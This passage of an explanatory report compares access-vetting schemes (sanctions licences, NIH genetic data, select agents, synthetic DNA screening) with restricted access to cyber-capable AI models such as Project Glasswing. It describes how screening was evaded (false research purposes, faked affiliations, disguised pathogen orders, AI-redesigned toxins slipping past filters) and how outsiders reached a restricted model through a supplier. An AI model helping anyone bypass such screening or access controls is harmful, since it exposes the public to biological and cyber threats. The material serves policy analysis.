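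Regulators have mostly responded by issuing guidance that banks need not refuse whole categories of customer. This guidance doesn't change the cost of vetting or the fee a small account brings in, which probably explains why the Treasury was still writing a strategy on the subject nine years after the Task Force's statement. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that refuse customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business, and to stop using "reputation risk" in supervision. The order removes one of the motives on the Task Force's list, but it doesn't reduce the cost of supervising a Somali money-transfer firm.

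### Licences and safe harbours

GitHub reopened in Iran under a specific licence, which OFAC granted to that company alone after long discussion. A general licence covers anyone whose activity fits its terms, without an application. OFAC had offered one for personal communications with Iran since 2014, so Six Colors, citing The Verge, thought Slack had been stricter than necessary even with users inside the country. It was less clear whether the licence covered Slack, because people use Slack mainly to talk about work.

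The word "personal" in the earlier licence in effect required companies to check users' purposes, which they cannot easily do for private messages. OFAC removed the word in September 2022, when it issued General License D-2 during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, who had been in police custody. The new licence also covered newer tools, such as cloud services and video calls. GitHub welcomed it, saying it would let other platforms serve Iranians without obtaining their own licences.

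A safe harbour goes further by protecting a company that takes certain steps, even if it turns out to have served a forbidden customer. OFAC does not offer one for ordinary online services. It does not require a compliance programme, but having one can reduce the penalty for a violation, as can reporting the violation and cooperating. The company is still liable, and its efforts count only after a violation has occurred.

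The Treasury created a safe harbour for shipping Russian oil under the price cap that took effect in December 2022. It protected shippers and insurers from strict liability if they collected signed price statements in good faith and a statement proved false. This kept legitimate companies in the trade, but it also gave dishonest traders a simple document to forge. A year later the Treasury tightened the scheme by requiring a new statement each time a ship loaded oil. In the simple model, a safe harbour raises the pass rate, but it also raises the leak rate unless the steps it requires are hard to fake.

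Licences also work only if companies use them, and Syria is a recent test. A general licence issued in January 2025 did not mention internet services, and the digital rights group Access Now complained about the omission. On 23 May 2025 the Treasury issued General License 25, which effectively let technology companies serve Syrians, according to EFF. The government ended the country-wide sanctions programme in mid-2025. After export controls had also loosened, GitHub restored private and paid features in Syria and expected the change to reach all accounts within a week.

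Others took longer. Fedora, a free operating system, became available in Syria only on 10 February 2026 (Wheeler, 2026, *Mrhbaan Syria! Fedora now available in Syria*). Its engineers had been blocking all Syrian internet addresses, and removing the block took seconds after months of discussion. A user on the forum of GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, was still asking the company to lift its restrictions after the sanctions programme had ended (*Request to Restore Full GitLab Access for Users in Syria*).

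Some of this delay had a legal basis, because the Commerce Department's export controls are separate from the Treasury's sanctions. The rest looks like over-compliance that continued after the reason for it was gone. A company may owe a penalty if it unblocks a country too early, but loses only a few small customers if it keeps blocking the country after the law has changed. GitHub moved sooner than most. Its policy page no longer lists Syria among the sanctioned territories for its online service, but still lists it as a country to which the company may not sell the version that customers run on their own computers.

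## Trusted-researcher schemes for genomic data, pathogens and synthetic DNA

A software company applying sanctions often knows little more about a user than an internet address and a payment record. Biologists who want sensitive data or materials have to tell suppliers much more, including where they work and often what they plan to do, and their employers may have to confirm it. The US government runs two schemes of this kind, one for genetic data held by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one for dangerous pathogens, which it calls select agents. Companies that make DNA to order run a looser scheme of their own.

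| | NIH genetic data | Select agents | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of access | One investigator's project, for each group of participants | One person at a registered laboratory | One order |
| Who vouches | The institution's signing official | The laboratory, after an FBI records check | The customer's institution, mainly when a sequence looks dangerous |
| Who answers for misuse | The investigator and the institution | The laboratory and the individual | Mostly the customer |
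| Time to approval | About two weeks for the committee, often months in all | Sometimes years for a new laboratory | Little delay unless the supplier has questions |
| Who is left out | Junior and independent researchers, and institutions in six countries | Anyone without a registered laboratory | Customers whose institution is hard to verify |

### Genetic data at the NIH

The NIH maintains or supports 28 collections of people's genetic data, with names removed. According to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, 21 of them restrict access. Some participants agreed only to certain kinds of research, and someone with the right technical means might be able to identify people from their data.

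To apply through dbGaP, an NIH database of genetic studies, a researcher outside the NIH must be a tenure-track professor, a senior scientist or the equivalent. The application then goes through these steps:

1. The investigator selects data and writes a statement of the planned research. Approval covers one "consent group" at a time, meaning the participants in a study who agreed to the same uses.
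2. A signing official at the investigator's institution approves the application. This official and the institution's IT director are ultimately responsible for enforcing proper use and security.
3. An NIH data access committee checks that the research fits what the participants agreed to.
4. The investigator downloads the data and can use them for a year. After that, the investigator must renew the project or close it, and on closure the signing official confirms that the data have been destroyed.

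Access doesn't follow an investigator to a new job, and a collaborator at another university has to apply separately. The NIH also publishes the research statement of every approved project, so other scientists can compare it with the papers that follow. But applicants generally don't have to list the students and technicians they supervise, so the NIH may not know everyone who handles the data.

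In fiscal year 2023 the NIH received about 47,200 requests, and its committees approved around 78%. The committees reject many requests because the research doesn't match the participants' consent, and applicants can revise and resubmit, so this figure is not the pass rate in the simple model.

A committee takes two weeks on average to review an application, but the whole process takes much longer. According to *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019), a straightforward application takes two to three months and a complicated one up to six. In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, only 37.5% of the 80 respondents who had used dbGaP got their first data in under three months. Much of the delay probably comes from the institution that has to vouch for the applicant. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, the university's lawyers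 were among those who had to review each application.

The committees are also short of time. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, an international survey of members of such committees, 71% said the work was not explicitly part of their job description. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving some of the work to software that compares the stated purpose with the participants' consent. In a trial, one such program agreed with the human committee on all 51 requests. It could make the review of honest applications much faster, but it does not check whether the stated purpose is true.

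### A false purpose and a false employer

In April 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked the NIH for data on about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. He said in his application that he would study differences in brain size and cognitive ability between men and women. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026) cites emails from court records in which a collaborator called this topic "a sneaky way" to get the data. The group wanted to compare the intelligence of races and did not expect the NIH to allow it. Pesta denies misleading the agency.

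The NIH granted access. Pesta and the collaborator, a graduate student, analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home, and Pesta sent the data to a foreign laboratory without permission. In September 2019, a month after the group published a paper on race and intelligence, the NIH told Pesta to stop. About a year later, while its investigation was still open, the NIH approved Pesta's request for data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows more than 11,000 children.

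In 2021 the agency suspended Pesta for three years, its heaviest penalty ever, and Cleveland State dismissed him the next year. By then the suspension could do little, and members of the group who were not eligible to apply have kept publishing papers that use the ABCD data. The ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* says that the people named in the article gave misleading information in their request.

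Pesta's application passed every check in the scheme because he held a suitable post at a real university and described a project the NIH would allow. The university eventually punished the misuse, but when he applied, its officials were no better able than the committee to tell that the stated purpose was false.

McIntire also reports that in 2024 a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university. A stronger identity check might have prevented that, and the NIH has since been adding checks through Login.gov and ID.me. Such a check would not have stopped Pesta, who applied under his own name.

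Known incidents are rare. McIntire counts at least 63 since 2007, while the NIH says it has approved more than 92,000 requests, about 1,500 for each incident. This ratio is not a leak rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many dishonest people applied. The incidents also vary in seriousness. Of 40 violations the NIH confirmed to GAO for July 2018 to May 2024, ten were failures to cite an NIH database in a paper.

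The NIH also has limited knowledge of what happens to data after a download. It finds violations through renewal forms, researchers' own reports and whistleblowers, and GAO criticised it for not proactively auditing security measures such as encryption. One of its programmes, All of Us, instead requires researchers to analyse data on the programme's own cloud platform, which raises an alert if someone moves a large amount of data or if an unauthorised researcher connects from abroad. This monitoring lets All of Us use a coarser check at the start. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* explains that the programme signs an agreement with the researcher's whole institution.

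### A country ban on top of project review

On 2 April 2025 the NIH announced that institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela would lose access to its restricted data two days later. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) cites a 2024 presidential order meant to keep Americans' sensitive data from these countries. A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was also ending projects already under way (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*).

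The NIH had been refusing new applicants from these countries since April 2024. It told GAO that a few requests had raised doubts about who was really making them, that reviewing such requests took too much work, and that it would probably reject many of them anyway. But its committees had been approving requests from these countries at about the same rate as all others, which makes the last reason doubtful. The countries accounted for about 7% of requests in 2023, nearly all from China, so the policy prevented roughly 2,600 approvals a year for their researchers.

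None of the 40 confirmed violations involved a country on the list. This is weaker evidence against the ban than it seems, because the NIH might never learn that a researcher had secretly given a copy of the data to a government. US intelligence agencies worry that China is gathering genetic data for purposes such as surveillance and coercion. But the ban excludes all honest cancer researchers in Shanghai and does little to stop someone willing to invent an American employer, as the researcher in 2024 did.

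The NIH rule, as written, depends on where an institution is, whereas the June 2026 order against Anthropic depended largely on a person's citizenship or residency status. The NIH rule lets a Chinese postdoctoral researcher in Ohio keep working, but not an American employed by a university in Beijing. The NIH could apply the rule within two days because every application already named an institution.

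New security standards have excluded some Americans as well. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, describes Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville who wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from the ABCD Study. The study began requiring secure servers for all its data because some of it was genetic. Louisville had none, so Lynn's group lost access for two months. Universities in poorer countries will presumably find the standard even harder to meet.

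In December 2025 the NIH proposed extending controlled access to 11 types of data from the research it funds, including personal health data and images of the head. The draft in the Federal Register (2025) would require repositories to review requests in advance, authenticate applicants and restrict sharing with the six countries. It would allow open sharing if participants explicitly agreed to it and the institution finds the risk very low. FABBS (2026), a federation of scientific societies, objected that the draft treats every type of data alike, although few NIH-funded datasets are large and sensitive enough to threaten national security.

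### The Select Agent Program

American laboratories must register with the government before they can hold the organisms that cause anthrax or Ebola, or certain toxins such as ricin. The Federal Select Agent Program, which two government departments run jointly, had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved individuals at the end of 2024.

An organisation applying to register lists the agents it wants and the rooms, people and work involved. Officials inspect the site before approving it and usually every three years afterwards, and they can also arrive unannounced. Laboratories need approval for later changes too, which gives officials much finer control than approving an organisation once. In 2024 officials approved 551 changes to the description of laboratories' work.

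Each person also needs a security risk assessment, which is valid for three years. New applicants send the FBI a form and two sets of fingerprints, and the bureau searches its records for legal grounds to disqualify them. In 2024 it found 18 people who were disqualified, while the programme granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the United States unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had been ruled mentally unfit by a court or similar body. Four of the 18 appealed and lost.

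The check refuses fewer than one applicant in 200, so its pass rate is probably close to 100% for scientists who already work in a registered laboratory. Everyone else is excluded before the check begins. A new laboratory may also wait a long time: one of the seven registrations that officials approved in 2024 dated from 2019, and four applications from 2022 and 2023 were still pending at the end of the year. (The applicant may cause part of such a delay, for instance if its building is not ready.)

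If a laboratory breaks the rules, the government can suspend or revoke its registration, refer the laboratory for fines, or notify the FBI. It suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses that year, eight of them due to record-keeping problems. The programme says that work in its laboratories has caused no known deaths since the programme began in 2003.

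Research that never took place is harder to measure. A 2010 presidential order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate work. In *PNAS* the same year, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues published a study of papers on anthrax and Ebola. They found that after the new laws of 2001 and 2002, more scientists entered the field and published more papers, but each paper took roughly two to five times as much research money. The government was spending heavily on biodefence at the time, so some of the extra cost per paper may reflect new buildings or less productive projects rather than security rules.

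Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations gave up their registrations. The three that did so in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Their research may have come to a natural end, or they may have decided it was no longer worth the paperwork.

### Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, for about 20 years. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges. Some doubt remains, because a National Academy of Sciences committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

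If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, he was among the best-vetted people in the field. He had a real need for anthrax, a long record of published work, and an employer with more power to investigate its staff than any university has. The FBI's records check did not exist in 2001, but it would probably have made no difference. It covers convictions and formal rulings, of which Ivins had none, and he kept his access for several years after the check began.

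Ivins did have a history of serious psychiatric trouble. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reported in 2011 that this history should have disqualified him, and that the Army could have found it in medical records it was entitled to see. The Army therefore had access to better evidence than the FBI's check would have provided, but failed to look at it.

The government has since put more of this work on employers. Laboratories holding the most dangerous agents, which it designated Tier 1, must assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. In 2024, 119 organisations, about half of those registered, held Tier 1 agents. Colleagues can notice changes that a records check every three years would miss, but they may be slow to report a respected scientist.

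A single malicious insider who goes undetected can do far more harm than a stranger, because the insider already has the material and knows how to use it.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the matching DNA by post. Because scientists can rebuild some viruses from their DNA, careful suppliers screen both the sequence and the customer. Software acts as a content filter by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff follow up on any matches. The user check on the customer is usually light unless the filter finds a match.

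For an ordinary order, the supplier confirms the customer's name, address and institution and checks the customer against lists of sanctioned people. US government guidance lists warning signs, such as a customer who is evasive about their affiliation or asks for delivery to a private address. If the sequence is dangerous, the supplier asks what it is for and looks for evidence that the customer does such work. That evidence may be a list of publications, confirmation from the institution's biosafety officer or, for genetic material that counts as a select agent, registration with the federal programme.

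Screening practice varies because much of it is voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has a common screening protocol, and its members are often said to hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Other suppliers may screen less. Screening costs money and slows some orders, so a supplier that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. Suppliers therefore have reason to screen too little, especially because the harm from a mistake would fall mostly on other people.

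Tests have found serious gaps in this screening. In a study that became public in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 of them sent the material. The fragments were legal to sell, but the result shows how much the customer check depends on the filter, because a supplier that does not recognise a sequence as dangerous has no reason to ask the customer more questions. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers fixed most of the problem, but about 3% of the designs most likely to work still got through.

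Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. A 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it.

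Customers without a well-known institution behind them, such as community laboratories, new companies and independent scientists, struggle most. A researcher at a small university in a poorer country may have a good reason for an order but no biosafety officer for the supplier to call. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also list applicants without institutional credentials among the hard cases for access to genetic data.

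### Employers and AI developers

These schemes work as well as they do because most applicants belong to an established institution that pays them, can inspect their laboratory, and has something to lose if it vouches for them carelessly. Someone with a personal subscription to an AI service usually has no such institution behind them. An AI developer could ask universities and companies to vouch for their biologists, but it would then shut out people without an institution, as the older schemes do.

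An AI developer would also face far more applicants. If 1% of ten million users asked for a restricted capability, the developer would have 100,000 applications to review, about twice as many as the NIH's committees receive in a year. A two-month wait may be tolerable for a three-year project, but few people would plan their use of an AI model two months ahead.

A developer that hosts its model can monitor use on its own computers, as All of Us does, so it could compare users' later requests with the purpose they gave when they applied. In this respect it is better placed than the NIH, whose data Pesta's collaborators could keep using after the suspension.

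## Project Glasswing: access by a short list of organisations

The NIH checks scientists who apply for genetic data. Anthropic mostly skipped this kind of application process for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, and picked the users itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it did not plan to release the model to the public and would instead give access to about 50 organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing.

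### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Earlier Claude models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. In the same test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mozilla had already patched those flaws, so the exploits threatened only people running an old version.

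Mythos Preview also found flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to the machine. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The developers of both programs have since fixed the flaws.

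Anthropic had no content filter strong enough for a general release, and it planned to test new filters first on a less dangerous Opus model.

Anthropic named 11 outside partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own code and open-source code. The company offered up to $100 million in free usage.

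### A low leak rate and a very low pass rate

A hand-picked list is the simplest user check. There is no application to forge, so an attacker has to break into a member organisation or recruit someone who works there. The leak rate should therefore be low.

The drawback is that such a short list probably excludes most of those who need access. In June Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. If the number is 200,000, a list of 50 covers one in 4,000.

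The list's benefits are larger than its membership suggests, because a repair to Firefox protects everyone who installs the update. If the list keeps a tenth of the benefit of a general release and lets through 0.1% of the harm, then in the simple model it is better than withholding when the harm ratio is below 100, and better than general release when the ratio is above about 0.9. Anyone who thinks Anthropic withheld too much has to argue either that the harm ratio was below about 0.9 or that the company could have built a check with a higher pass rate.

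Bloomberg reported in April that access had also leaked to a small group of outsiders, who had been using Mythos Preview since launch day. Fortune (2026), relaying that report, said one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group had guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. It had not used the model for cyberattacks.

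Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The company's statement supports the general outline of the report, but the details rest on Bloomberg's reporting. Limiting access to a list of organisations works only if every supplier with a technical route to the model is also secure.

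### From 50 organisations to 200

In late April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about misuse. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model, which the National Security Agency (NSA) was using.

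Anthropic disputed the second point. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing new members with the government. The government had not yet required a licence for the model, but the list still had about 50 organisations in late May.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the government. This was twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

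Anthropic used two criteria to choose members. First, a successful attack on the organisation's code had to be potentially catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most members could affect more than 100 million people. Second, the organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. The first criterion raises the benefit per member and the second lowers the leak rate, but both make it hard for small organisations to join.

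*Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) notes that the new group included government bodies and that Anthropic declined to name the members. Outsiders therefore could not judge how well Anthropic had applied its criteria. Apart from the interruption caused by the export order in June, the list remained the main route to the model until October, when Anthropic moved the members into a three-tier programme.

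### What the members found, and how much anyone repaired

In a progress report on 22 May, Anthropic said that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for repairs, but there were signs of them, such as a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with more than five times the usual number of patches.

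Much more is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's May figures, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard gives the later ones.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
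| Patches Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote of the early results that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Outside security firms have since reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. Anthropic engaged those firms, but maintainers have also issued public advisories for many of the flaws, so most of the findings are probably real.

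In May, Anthropic offered three explanations for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses those patches. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly.

The first explanation no longer holds, because by November every flaw reported by 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, Anthropic would know of repairs for only 39% of them. Unannounced patches would raise that figure, and some reports were false alarms that needed no repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check. Still, it seems clear that volunteers cannot repair flaws nearly as fast as the model finds them.

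### The case that Anthropic withheld too much

In June, R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, made the broadest case against the list. It argues that access to the best models favours defenders. A bank can run the model on its own source code, which an attacker usually can't see, and repairing a flaw permanently removes it. Each month without access prolongs the exposure of banks, hospitals and utilities, and a short list leaves out nearly all of them. In the simple model's terms, R Street thinks the harm ratio is well below 1.

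According to Tolomia, for example, the large American banks that had Mythos passed findings on to community and regional banks that did not. These findings help a small bank with software it shares with the large banks, but not with code that only it uses. Anthropic also originally required members to keep their findings inside the programme, though it later let them inform regulators, open-source maintainers and the public.

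Foreign governments had a similar grievance. All 11 outside partners that Anthropic named in April were American. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) pointed out that much of the software and infrastructure the world depends on is outside the United States, and that defenders in allied countries also need help. The June expansion partly addressed this complaint, but 15 countries is still a small share of the world.

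Another objection is that an AI company decides who gets access. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access and called AI companies the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity, since a security firm with the best model can find flaws that its competitors miss. The named partners included two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. R Street adds that large firms can afford the lawyers and lobbyists to get onto access lists, and that developers may learn to compete for official favour instead of building better products.

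This description is accurate. Anthropic did choose winners, and it had a commercial interest in its choices because members pay for the model once their free usage runs out. But choosing organisations by how many people depend on their software will favour large companies even if nobody lobbies. Publishing the criteria and opening the application process would answer the objection better than a longer secret list.

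### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic limited access so that the most widely used software could be repaired before other AI companies had models as capable as Mythos Preview. It expected many of them to have such models within 6 to 12 months of June, perhaps without safeguards. There was good evidence that the danger was real. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

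Ee and Kraprayoon support giving defenders a head start, which other researchers have called an adaptation buffer, but they think most defenders need more than a model to benefit from it. Hospitals, ports and water companies often lack the staff to act on a list of flaws, and a badly tested patch can bring down a system. They want governments to pay for finished tools and for engineers to install them. If they are right, giving Mythos to every small hospital in April would have prevented fewer attacks than R Street assumes.

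The shortage of patches also partly supports Anthropic's decision to limit access. Sending more reports to tired volunteers would have achieved little, and a public release would have helped attackers find the same unpatched flaws. But companies can patch their own code without waiting for volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November in response to Anthropic's reports. Companies like these probably lost the most from the short list.

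In August, Anthropic began to serve more defenders without giving them the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could run Claude Security with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Customers selected code and got back a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested patches, but they couldn't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security firms to put Mythos inside their products on the same terms.

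This raises the pass rate by changing what a customer receives. A firm Anthropic would never have trusted with the model can still have its code scanned. Some risk remains, because attackers can also use a description of a flaw in popular open-source code. Anthropic says the product is for code that the customer owns, but it did not explain how it checks ownership. The company could have offered something similar in April, without exploits or direct prompting, and this is the most convincing evidence that it withheld too much during the first four months. However, building and testing the safeguards presumably took some of that time.

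### Whether open models made the list pointless

If attackers can download a model that does the same job, withholding Mythos protects nobody. R Street makes this argument too, and relies on an experiment by Aisle, a company that sells AI tools for finding and repairing flaws.

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test that Aisle ran using a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. Aisle isolated the function containing the flaw and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them with open weights. It also told them what the function did and that part of its input came from the network. All eight found the flaw. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge), compared with $25 or more for Mythos Preview.

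Results varied more on the old OpenBSD flaw. One open model explained it fully, another explained part of it, and a third judged the code robust, although it had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly.

The experiment's weak point is that Aisle showed the models where to look. A large codebase can contain hundreds of thousands of files, and a model that searches all of them has to recognise safe code as well as dangerous code. After a reader raised this problem, Aisle gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. Only one model correctly judged it safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. If a model wrongly flagged a tenth of 100,000 safe functions, someone would have to sort through 10,000 false alarms to find one real flaw.

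Fort acknowledges that the tests do not show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw unaided. Aisle concludes that the surrounding system, which selects code and checks the results, matters more than the model. Aisle sells such a system, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its *System Over Model* provides further evidence. It describes a simple scanner that searches whole codebases without a hint. The scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw when running on models as small as the cheapest one in the first test. It also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed, which is better evidence because nobody could have designed the scanner around flaws that were still unknown.

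Anthropic itself used a similar argument when it defended Fable 5 against the government by pointing to weaker models that found the same flaws.

Open models therefore seem to be fair substitutes for Mythos in finding flaws, at least for people who can build a good scanner. They were probably much worse substitutes in writing exploits. The Decoder reported that Aisle and a second group that replicated some of Anthropic's results both did not rule out that Mythos had an advantage there, though they expected it to shrink. Fort adds that defenders need complete exploits far less often than they need reliable detection and patches. If so, exploit writing was both the hardest part of Mythos to replace and the most helpful to attackers, which is a good reason for keeping the model from the public.

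It also means two of R Street's complaints weaken each other. If open models are good enough for attackers, the excluded hospitals and banks can use them too, so they lost little by being left off the list. Otherwise, the list kept something valuable from attackers.

Any such advantage is temporary. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models usually lag the best models by about eight months, so they would catch up with Mythos Preview in December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in late August more than a hundred companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attackers with cheap AI tools. The list seems to have given defenders several months, but the maintainers of open-source software could use only part of that time.

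### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict access to some knowledge more tightly than Anthropic ever restricted access to Mythos. In recent months, researchers at both companies separately used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and limited who can see the findings. They will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

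Anthropic had been much more open before. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained how Mythos Preview had found better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on some of the newer "post-quantum" methods, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. None of these attacks threatened a system in use, whereas the secret findings concern encryption that people rely on today. The companies say, however, that there is no immediate danger.

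*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

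Anthropic could report a flaw in Firefox to Mozilla, which can repair it, and keep everyone else waiting. But when a common encryption method has a weakness, every organisation that uses the method has to replace it, and the two companies expect their own move to post-quantum methods to last into the first half of 2027. Organisations can switch without knowing what is wrong with the old method, so the government can give defenders most of the benefit of disclosure by telling them to hurry, as the NSA did on 2 December, while keeping the dangerous details secret.

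The secrecy still caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government said which standards were affected or how badly, and that increasingly dire rumours spread in the absence of this information. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. In Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), *The world is not ending*, a US official felt the need to say that nobody had to hoard food.

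Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, accepts secrecy of this kind but opposes a pause in research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that developers need time to protect systems before dangerous findings become public. Slowing the research itself is different, in Goldwasser's view, because people trust an encryption method only after experts have tried for years to break it. Nor can anyone assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause would leave a rival free to find the same weakness, and nobody would have warned its targets. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

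The officials' fear of theft is the best reply to this, since nobody can steal a discovery that the companies have not made. Its weight depends on how close other laboratories are. If they are months behind, a pause gives up the warning and gains little. If they are years behind, the American companies' own files may be the quickest way for a foreign government to learn of the weakness, and the risk depends on how well the companies guard them. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview on its first day, which is a reason for caution about the companies' security. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's essay in their statement and announced no pause.

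## Tiered programmes for security professionals at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. OpenAI had been taking applications for its own scheme since February 2026, and in October Anthropic rebuilt its older Cyber Verification Program so that applicants, as well as Glasswing members, could get access to Mythos. Both application schemes sort security professionals into tiers, and applicants who want to write attacks must supply more evidence than those who only want to stop them.

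### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, when its strongest model for security work was GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that filters hinder honest work because the purpose of a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" is unclear. OpenAI therefore let individuals prove their identity through an automated check so that the filters would interrupt them less. A few organisations could get more permissive models by invitation.

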